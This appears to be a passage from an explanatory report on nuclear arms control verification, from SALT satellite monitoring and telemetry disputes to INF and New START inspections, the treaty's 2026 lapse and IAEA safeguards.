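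Much of this evidence would have disappeared from Lop Nur long ago. Argon-37 from an explosion in June 2020 would have passed through about 60 half-lives by now, leaving too little to measure. Longer-lived products such as caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, would still be in the cavity, and inspectors could find them by drilling if they knew the location.

The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction. Seismologists therefore try to locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres with 90% confidence, which is hard to do for weak signals. For the two events of June 2020, a single inspection area could not have contained both published coordinates, let alone the test site as well. Washington would have needed a better location from another source before asking for an inspection.

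No state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states named in one of its annexes. Nine ratifications are missing: those of the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran, Egypt and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. For now, as Rudaw reported, only the monitoring stations operate. States also cannot yet use the procedure for demanding an explanation from one another, or the confidence-building measures, under which governments would voluntarily report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more.

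In the meantime, the CTBTO practises with large field exercises. The third, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, began on 10 October 2026 in Namibia's Erongo Region and was due to last until 20 November. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), about 250 people took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment and a temporary base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. They investigated a made-up case of a suspected test. The teams had to search about 900 square kilometres, close to the legal maximum, for sites the organisers had planted, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

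The CTBTO (2025) planned for the exercise to test almost every part of an inspection together, from measuring techniques to data handling and transport, while outside evaluators watched. Such an exercise can show whether a team finds what is there in the time allowed, which no calculation of seismic coverage can. It cannot test whether 30 governments would vote to inspect a nuclear power, or whether that power would let the inspectors in. The teams were still in the desert in early November, when Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported 188 signatories.

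## Missile limits monitored by satellite, radar and radio interception

During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles without letting each other's inspectors near them. Each government had to check the other with its own national technical means. Negotiators therefore chose to limit large objects that satellites could photograph: the underground silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the launch tubes on submarines, and big radars.

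### Counting launchers

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the SALT I accords, froze the number of silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it also allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine launch tubes. An official American account of the agreement, hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), describes the Soviet silo total as an estimate that included silos still under construction. The two governments did not set up an agreed database of their forces until SALT II, which they signed in June 1979.

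Neither agreement counted stored missiles, because satellites cannot see missiles inside warehouses. SALT II banned spare missiles at launch sites and equipment for reloading silos quickly, but it set no limit on missiles stored elsewhere. In 1987 the House Intelligence Committee still listed undeployed missiles among the gaps in American surveillance, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*. Later treaties used on-site inspections to narrow that gap.

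Warheads were also out of sight, and by 1979 many missiles carried several, each aimed at a different target (known as MIRV). SALT II therefore used counting rules, which count a launcher according to its type, whatever it actually contains. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted toward a limit of 1,200, even if some held single-warhead missiles.

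A press article in the CIA Reading Room, the agency's online archive, describes how American monitors could apply this rule. Satellites photographed the silo or submarine tube before a test launch. During the flight, radar in Turkey and intercepted radio signals showed whether the missile made the manoeuvres needed to aim and release several warheads. If it did, even without releasing anything, every launcher of the same design counted as MIRVed from then on. In two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for different missiles looked too similar to tell apart, so the negotiators counted all of them as MIRVed.

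The treaty also capped the warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the highest number its owner had tested on it. The cap was ten for the largest Soviet missile, the RS-20, and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had deployed the Minuteman III with no more than three and promised not to exceed that. If the United States had secretly put seven warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman IIIs, it would have gained 2,200 warheads without changing anything a satellite could see.

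Several other provisions were based on what monitors could observe. In the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a new submarine's launch tubes count toward the limits once it begins sea trials, and a new bomber counts once it leaves the assembly plant. The Soviet Union also had to alter 31 bombers that it used as tankers, so that American monitors could see that the planes could not fly bombing missions.

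The United States counted Soviet missiles precisely but was still surprised by their size. The 1972 agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but contained no agreed definition of "heavy". The Soviet Union then fitted the SS-19, a much larger missile than its predecessor, into slightly enlarged silos. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) that this had circumvented the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained. SALT II defined heavy missiles by weight and limited any increase in a silo's internal volume to 32%. A silo could therefore become about 15% wider or 32% deeper, but not both.

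### What satellites could see

In 1972 Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, called photographic satellites the primary means of verifying SALT, in a speech that The Space Review quotes. A camera's resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail it can separate from its surroundings. Even a perfect camera has a limit, because light spreads slightly as it passes through an opening. On the ground, that limit is about

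*r* = 1.22 × *λ* × *h* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *h* the satellite's altitude and *D* the diameter of the lens or mirror. For green light, an altitude of 250 kilometres and a mirror one metre across, *r* is about 15 centimetres. Haze and vibration make real images worse. An analyst usually needs several of these smallest details across an object to recognise it, so a camera with 10-metre resolution can reveal a large building but hardly a silo door.

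Satellite images with finer resolution usually cover less area. If each image covers a square 10 kilometres on a side, photographing the whole Soviet Union once takes about 224,000 images, all of which must be examined. Satellites were therefore much better at checking known missile fields than at searching the rest of the country.

Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's opportunities to photograph the same place. Suppose a satellite passes every three days and cloud hides the site on 60% of its passes. It then needs 2.5 passes on average, or about a week, to get a clear image. The chance of ten cloudy passes in a row is only 0.6% if the weather on each pass is independent, although cloud that lingers for weeks makes long gaps more likely. Such delays matter little for a silo that takes a year to build, but much more for a missile on a truck, which can leave its shelter and return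 between two passes and is hidden under the shelter's roof even in clear weather.

Both SALT agreements therefore prohibited interference with the other side's national technical means and deliberate concealment that impeded verification. SALT II specifically banned shelters over silos that impeded verification. But neither government had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The agreements did not define "national technical means", which avoided discussing secret systems but led to disputes about what the term covered.

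The Senate committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment under SALT II. But it also found that American complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance, had stopped the concealment from expanding.

### The radar horizon

Monitors could count launchers by satellite, but they needed radar and radio receivers to learn what a missile could do in flight. A radar sends radio pulses and times their echoes to measure an object's distance. Repeated measurements give the missile's path and speed, and may show when it releases other objects.

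The curve of the Earth limits how far a radar can see. If the radar's height is *h*ᵣ and the target's height is *h*ₜ, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres is about

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*ᵣ + √*h*ₜ)

The factor would be 3.57 if radio waves travelled in straight lines, but it rises to 4.12 because the lower atmosphere bends them slightly downward. For a radar 100 metres above sea level and a missile at an altitude of 200 kilometres, the formula gives 4.12 × (10 + 447), or about 1,900 kilometres. This somewhat overestimates the range, because for most of the missile's climb there is almost no air to bend the waves. Straight-line geometry gives about 1,640 kilometres.

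When the missile is 10 kilometres up, the same radar can detect it from at most about 450 kilometres away. Monitors far from a launch site therefore miss the start of the flight, however powerful their radar is. Mountains can hide even more of the flight. The United States monitored the end of Soviet test flights from Shemya Island in Alaska and from ships and aircraft, because many test missiles came down on or near the Kamchatka peninsula.

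### Missile telemetry and encryption

During a test flight, instruments inside the missile take measurements such as acceleration, engine pressure and fuel use. The missile transmits these measurements, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground, and a foreign receiver with a clear line of sight can record them too. Analysts hoped to learn a missile's engine type and power, fuel, lifting capacity, range, guidance and accuracy from telemetry, according to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (Bernard, 2016).

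Analysts first had to match an intercepted signal to a particular test, then work out which channel carried which measurement and how the engineers had encoded it. They could then use basic physics to estimate warhead weights and a missile's throw-weight, the total weight of its warheads and the equipment that releases them. For example, if an engine with a known thrust of 10,000 newtons accelerates the last part of a missile at 2 metres per second squared, dividing thrust by acceleration gives a mass of 5,000 kilograms. If the acceleration rises to 2.2 after the missile drops an object, the remaining mass is about 4,545 kilograms, so the object weighed about 455 kilograms.

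SALT II made these estimates more important. It allowed each side one new type of ICBM and treated a missile as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5%. A satellite photograph might show a missile's length but not its throw-weight, and encrypted telemetry would hide much of the evidence for throw-weight.

As a compromise, the negotiators let each government encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. The governments still had to argue over which measurements verification required, and an American official who complained about a particular channel risked revealing what American receivers could pick up and decode. In the 1980s President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* claims that the Soviets encrypted more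 than 90% of the test data from one missile, the SS-X-25, to hide that it was a second new type. The foundation opposed the arms control policy of the day, which makes its account of Soviet motives less reliable, but encryption had become a serious dispute.

Even a ban on encryption would have left a loophole. Robinson's trade-press article *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (April 1979) reported that Soviet engineers were developing recorders that would store test data on the missile and return the tapes by parachute. Monitors would then have had no transmission to intercept. Under the START treaty of 1991, the two governments agreed to limit encryption and to exchange telemetry tapes from certain tests, so monitors no longer had to capture that data from a distance.

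### The loss of the Iranian listening posts

In early 1979 the Iranian revolution forced the CIA to abandon two listening posts in northern Iran. The United States had already lost a site in Pakistan by 1970 and another in Ethiopia in the mid-1970s, and Turkey had suspended American operations for three years from 1975. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* describes these closures as major setbacks. In these cases, national technical means depended heavily on the countries that hosted the sites, even if they needed no help from the country being observed.

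The Iranian posts were valuable because of their position. A former CIA official wrote in a letter, preserved in the CIA Reading Room's *Press Clippings July 1979* (1979), that one was about 600 miles (965 kilometres) from Tyuratam, the Soviet test range now known as Baikonur. The horizon formula also applies to radio receivers, so if the post stood 2,000 metres above sea level, it could receive a missile's signals once the missile had climbed to about 36 kilometres. At twice the distance, the missile would have to reach about 180 kilometres, and much of its powered flight would be over by then. Critics of SALT II argued that the Caucasus Mountains also blocked the view from Turkey.

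The United States looked to high-flying aircraft for a replacement. A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft at 20 kilometres, the same 1,930 kilometres from the launch site, would have a line of sight to the missile once it climbed to about 107 kilometres. But the flights needed Turkish permission. In September 1979 Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit told the American ambassador that Turkey would not agree to them over Soviet objections, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State*. Ecevit preferred improving existing ground stations, but the ambassador replied that these could not collect the required data.

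The loss came as the Senate prepared to consider SALT II. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the United States would need until 1983 or 1984 to recover its full capability, but only about a year to recover enough to verify the treaty adequately. He argued, in a statement reprinted in the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), that each new or modified Soviet ICBM would require about 20 test flights over several years, so monitors could miss some and still assess the missile from the rest.

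Probability partly supports Brown's argument. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of getting useful data from each of 20 tests, they would have a 99% chance of getting it from at least five. But if mountains and the horizon hid the same part of every flight, monitors would learn no more about that part from 20 tests than from one. Brown's argument was therefore strongest for measurements that monitors could make later in the flight or with other sensors. The administration also released details of a recent test of a very large Soviet missile to show that it had tracked the flight without the Iranian posts, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*.

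Senator Jake Garn said that the loss made verification impossible, and Senator John Glenn had serious doubts. Senator Joseph Biden, a member of the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted in Time's *Spies in the Sky* that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the vote. In October, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the United States could monitor most counting provisions with high or high-moderate confidence, most limits on missile characteristics with high to moderate confidence, and a few provisions with only low confidence. It also concluded that the treaty would make monitoring easier, since without it the Soviets could conceal whatever they liked.

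The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the U.S. Senate never voted on whether to ratify SALT II. Both countries still said they would observe the treaty's limits, until the United States abandoned that commitment in 1986.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. Such defences need large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors toward them, and those radars take years to build. Both sides also wanted to keep early-warning radars, which can be hard to tell apart from missile-defence radars, so the treaty separated the two by location. Article VI, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A radar there can warn of an attack but is less useful for defending the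 interior.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The antenna faced northeast across almost 3,000 miles of Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that American analysts concluded construction had been under way for several years. Later accounts usually put the start at about 1979 or 1980.

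Moscow said that the station was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but the direction of the antenna made this hard to believe. That direction was poorly suited to following satellites but would close the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet arms control official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward.

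In 1987 the Soviet government let American visitors tour the unfinished station. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October it transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but Washington continued to demand its destruction. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty. *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, a report of his speech, quotes him comparing the station's size to that of the Egyptian pyramids. By then the Soviet government had decided to dismantle the station.

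American monitors took three or four years to find a building ten storeys high, a delay that satellite resolution cannot explain. *Soviet SALT Cheating* (Heritage Foundation, 1983) says a satellite found it during a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union. This suggests that the delay came from having to search a vast area where analysts had no particular reason to look.

American analysts expected the radar to begin operating in 1987, which left Washington about four years to respond. By Carter and Nitze's standard, the detection was probably timely, especially if Hafemeister is right that the radar had little military value. But much of that time was available only because construction was slow. If the station had taken three years to build instead of about eight, satellites might not have found it until it was working. Even with early discovery, the Soviet admission took another six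 years.

### Commercial satellites and China's silo fields

Until the 1980s, the public had to rely largely on governments for evidence of this kind. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar from Space Media Network, a Swedish company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The image appeared to support the American charge. The best commercial images then had a resolution of about 10 metres, enough to show a building of that size.

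By 2021, private companies were photographing most of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of three to five metres. That June, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute reported about 120 silos under construction near Yumen in western China. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, apparently planned for about 110 silos. Researchers soon identified a third near Ordos. The three fields together have about 320 silos.

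The researchers could recognise the fields by their pattern. China had covered many of the construction sites with inflatable domes, spaced about three kilometres apart in a grid. The domes hid the work inside. SALT II would have prohibited such concealment if it impeded verification, but China had never accepted such a limit. At a resolution of three metres, a dome 50 metres across is about 17 pixels wide, and dozens of identical domes in an empty desert are easy to notice. Construction at Yumen had begun in about March 2020, some 15 months before the public learned of it. American intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

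Finding the silos did not show how many missiles China would put in them. Some analysts suggested that China might move a smaller number of missiles among the silos and leave many empty, so that an attacker would have to target every one. In December 2025, the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles across the three fields, or roughly one for every three silos. Outside researchers can count the silos in commercial images, but they are much less likely to be able to check the Pentagon's estimate once the lids are closed.

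## On-site inspection of missiles, from the INF Treaty to the end of New START

Satellites cannot photograph the inside of warehouses or sealed missile canisters. This became a more serious problem with the INF Treaty of December 1987, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those in storage. To check compliance, each government let the other's inspectors into its missile bases.

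### The baseline count

Each side first had to declare its missiles and launchers. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites, and the United States 846 missiles and 289 launchers at 31 sites, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The lists included technical data such as weights. Site diagrams marked the boundaries of the areas open to inspection.

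In the summer of 1988, inspectors spent 60 days comparing these lists with what they found. The Federation of American Scientists reports that American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams carried out 31. The Americans left out only the missile factory at Votkinsk, where they were setting up a permanent watch. Because they visited nearly every declared site, they did not need to use sampling.

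Both governments had eliminated all their declared missiles by the end of May 1991. After that, inspectors had a simpler task than they would have had under a numerical limit. Finding even one SS-20, the main Soviet missile covered by the ban, would have proved a violation, so they did not need to count how many were at a base.

### The watch at the Votkinsk gate

The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at its Votkinsk factory, where it wanted to keep assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long, respectively. American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could leave the factory in an SS-25 canister.

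The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors outside the factory around the clock for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter it. Any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile had to stop at the gate, where the inspectors could weigh and measure it. They could also measure the missile through its canister with a radiographic scanner, which works like a medical X-ray machine. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

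Opening canisters would have been a weak check by itself. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year and four had been disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have had only a 35% chance of finding at least one. The scanner could check every missile, so both sides took its use seriously.

In March 1990 the American inspectors and the Soviets quarrelled over a missile that the Soviets wanted to send out unscanned. A former inspector recalls in The Moscow Times (2015) that the American site commander asked to have the canister opened as the next best option. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The Soviets then took the railcar out of the building and again demanded that the Americans let it leave without a scan. Looking inside the canister gave the inspectors reasonable evidence, but they could not have done this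 for every shipment.

### Telling missiles apart by their neutrons

The Soviet Union also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where the missiles sat in canisters on mobile launchers, far from the Votkinsk scanner. To tell the two missiles apart there, the negotiators relied on the number of nuclear warheads, which was three on an SS-20 and one on an SS-25. Plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, so inspectors could measure them without opening the canister.

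To set a standard for comparison, an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s in the summer of 1989 and measured the neutrons outside the canisters of both missiles. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At a converted base, inspectors later measured each canister and compared the result with the SS-25 benchmark. They accepted the missile as permitted if the two differed by no more than 50%; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out these rules.

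The 50% margin allowed for variation between measurements. If three warheads gave off three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20's neutron count would have been about 200% above the benchmark, well outside the margin. Differences in warhead design and detector position would have changed that figure, so the inspectors needed real measurements.

The detector identified the warheads, not the missile, so an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed. The treaty therefore let inspectors pick one canister at random and have it opened, even if all the readings were normal. If one of the nine missiles at a base was disguised, inspectors had an 11% chance of finding it on each visit. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the radiation measurements were the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the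 nuclear parts of the weapons.

### Data exchange under New START

The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and kept American inspectors at Votkinsk. It expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, entered into force only in February 2011, so for 14 months neither side inspected the other. New START required Russia to notify the United States before new missiles left Votkinsk, but it did not restore continuous monitoring at the factory.

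New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each government could conduct up to 18 inspections a year.

These inspections checked a large body of data that the governments exchanged. Twice a year each side declared its total number of deployed warheads, how many were on land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and how many were at each base. Between these updates it notified the other side when a missile moved or changed status, such as by going into storage. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier made up of letters and numbers, which inspectors could read on the spot and look up in the database.

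To hide a missile, Russian officials would have had to keep its identifying number, reported movements and physical location consistent for years. If they had reported a missile as being in storage while it was deployed at a base, inspectors might have read its number there, or a satellite might have photographed it moving on a day that didn't match the reports.

Inspectors counted warheads in what the treaty called a Type One inspection. When they arrived at a missile or submarine base, their hosts had to declare how many warheads were on each deployed missile. After the declaration, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Since the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, they had to give the right number for all of them. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, and inspectors could use neutron detectors to check that an object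 declared non-nuclear really was.

### The chance of finding a false entry

When the Senate considered New START in 2010, American officials counted 35 Russian sites open to inspection. If the declaration for one site were false, inspectors who visited 18 different sites at random in a year would have a 51% chance (18 divided by 35) of visiting it. If they chose each site independently and could return to the same one, the chance would fall to 41%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because only ten of the 18 inspections could cover deployed missiles. The other eight were for missiles and launchers that were not deployed.

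Even at the right base, inspectors counted the warheads on only one missile per visit, so at most ten missiles a year. In its last data update, in September 2022, Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, of which perhaps 480 were missiles. Inspectors would have had about a 2% chance of discovering a false entry for a single missile in a year.

A cheater would also have tried to concentrate extra warheads on a few missiles rather than add one to each of many. The table applies the formula for random checks to ten counts a year, on the assumption that each altered missile carries four undeclared warheads.

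| Undeclared warheads | Missiles altered, out of 480 | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 40 | 10 | 19% | 47% |
| 200 | 50 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 | 125 | 95% | over 99% |

So ten counts a year would probably have missed a few dozen extra warheads but would very likely have exposed several hundred. This is a good result if the aim is to detect significant violations, since 40 extra warheads would have added less than 3% to Russia's permitted total, while 500 would have added nearly a third.

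The calculation treats every missile as equally likely to be chosen, but inspectors chose the base first and could use intelligence to pick a suspicious one, which would have improved their chances of finding extra warheads. A government that knew where inspectors had been recently might have lowered those chances by hiding its extra warheads elsewhere. The percentages also leave out deterrence. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) argues that the risk of being caught could discourage false declarations. The total of 1,550 counted warheads includes one for each heavy bomber, even though a bomber could carry many more.

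Most importantly, the calculation covers only declared missiles at declared sites. Inspectors had no right to visit any other place they found suspicious.

### Missiles outside the inspectors' reach

The INF Treaty had the same gap. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union had not listed these missiles in its declaration and said they belonged to its allies. In East Germany and Czechoslovakia, the baseline inspections had covered only sites on the Soviet list. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty, and that its inspectors did not verify the later destruction of other countries' missiles.

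A much more damaging dispute began after INF inspections had ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on intelligence rather than inspectors, publicly accused Russia of having tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729.

Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, described in November 2018 how Russia had hidden the purpose of its 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty allowed a party to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. An analyst had to establish that both tests involved the same missile to recognise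 the violation.

The United States gave Russia the names of companies involved in making the missile and its launcher, the launcher's internal Russian designation, and the coordinates of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The United States did not publish the underlying evidence, so outsiders could not judge it. By early 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that Konstantin Kosachev, a senior Russian legislator, dismissed the anonymous reports as part of an information war.

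Russia consistently denied the violation and made its own accusations against the United States. Russia Matters lists both sides' accusations. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia settle the dispute by exhibiting the missile, and compared the idea to the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile canister and launcher near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, saying that a static display could not prove how far the missile could fly.

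They had a point, because visitors to the exhibition saw a closed canister and heard a figure from their hosts, whereas in 1988 each side had measured the disputed quantity itself, the yield of an explosion. A visit would have been more useful if American specialists could have measured the missile and its fuel tank, though they would still have had to estimate the range. Inspections under the old INF rules might not have settled the question either. Inspectors could not have examined a new missile at an undeclared factory or test range, and they could not have determined its range from its exterior.

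American intelligence detected the missile at least three years before its reported deployment, which was probably early enough to respond. But Russia did not give up the missile after it was detected, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

### From the pandemic to the last day of New START

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. It stopped sending data and notifications but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's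 *New START on the Brink*.

The United States considered Russia's suspension legally invalid. It nevertheless responded by withholding its own data and notifications and denying Russian inspectors access to American bases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports. Each government could still observe the other's silos, submarines and mobile launchers with its own satellites, but no longer had a current declaration to compare with what it saw.

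In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit during 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but it said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department did not consider this a threat to American national security. Its earlier reports after the suspension had also found no large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

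In its last update, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. A modern Russian missile submarine has 16 launch tubes, and each of its missiles can carry about six warheads. When such a submarine returns from a long repair and reloads its missiles, the total can rise by about 96. Satellites may show that the submarine is back at sea but not how many warheads it carries. Under the treaty, Russia would have reported the change, and inspectors might have counted the warheads on one of the missiles.

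The State Department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt. The declarations would still have forced Russia either to admit that it had exceeded a limit or to risk being caught in a specific lie.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed the previous September that both sides keep to its limits for another year, but the United States did not agree. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department defended letting the treaty lapse. He counted the long-range and shorter-range nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia and China as six categories and pointed out that New START covered only two of them, American and Russian long-range weapons, RFE/RL reported. But the treaty's end left monitors with less information about those two categories without giving them any more about the other four.

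### What remains in December 2026

The United States and Russia still watch each other with satellites, radars and radio receivers. They also still notify each other of missile launches and keep their nuclear risk reduction centres open around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Launch notifications reduce the danger that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but neither side can use them to count the warheads on the other's missiles in silos.

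Commercial satellites help outsiders too. CafeF's *Phương Tây giật mình* reports that in November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies concluded from images taken in June that Russia may have begun deploying its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, at a base in Siberia. Earlier images showed a crater where a Sarmat test destroyed its silo in September 2024, according to Digi24's *Amenințări și teste eșuate*. Russian sources say the missile can carry up to 15 warheads. Under New START, Russia would have had to declare during an inspection how many each missile actually carried, but foreign analysts now have to estimate the number.

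American lawmakers may also learn less. While New START was in force, the administration had to certify each year that American satellites and other national technical means were sufficient to monitor Russian compliance, and report any sign that Russia planned to exceed the treaty's limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to restore such oversight by law.

No successor agreement exists. Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two governments talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Later that month a State Department official said he knew of no such understanding, according to *State Department Official*, an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. By August there was no dialogue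 between the two countries, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits and provides for no data exchange or inspections. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with Washington alone or with China included, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

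The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the three countries might one day voluntarily promise to observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could probably accept this limit, since it would stay below 700 even if it loaded all its launchers. Satellites could count most of the silos, submarines and bombers, much as they did under SALT. But a silo counts as deployed only when it contains a missile, and no inspectors would be there to check. The promise also would not limit warheads, so all three governments could add more to their existing missiles without breaking it.

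## Nuclear safeguards: checking declared material and searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the uranium and plutonium that a country would need to make a nuclear weapon, whereas missile inspectors look for finished weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

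Panda and McKeon distinguish safeguards, which check whether a single state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, from arms control verification, which checks promises that states have made to each other. IAEA inspectors work for an international agency, not for a rival government as the American inspectors at Votkinsk did. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can report it to the UN Security Council. The checks are also one-sided, because the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises only offer the IAEA a list of facilities from which it may choose some to inspect, and the agency does not count their warheads.

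### Quantities and deadlines

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that bomb makers need. Enrichment plants raise that share, today usually with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel.

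The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The last column of the table gives the IAEA's traditional goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion of material from peaceful use.

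| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds such as oxides | as above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
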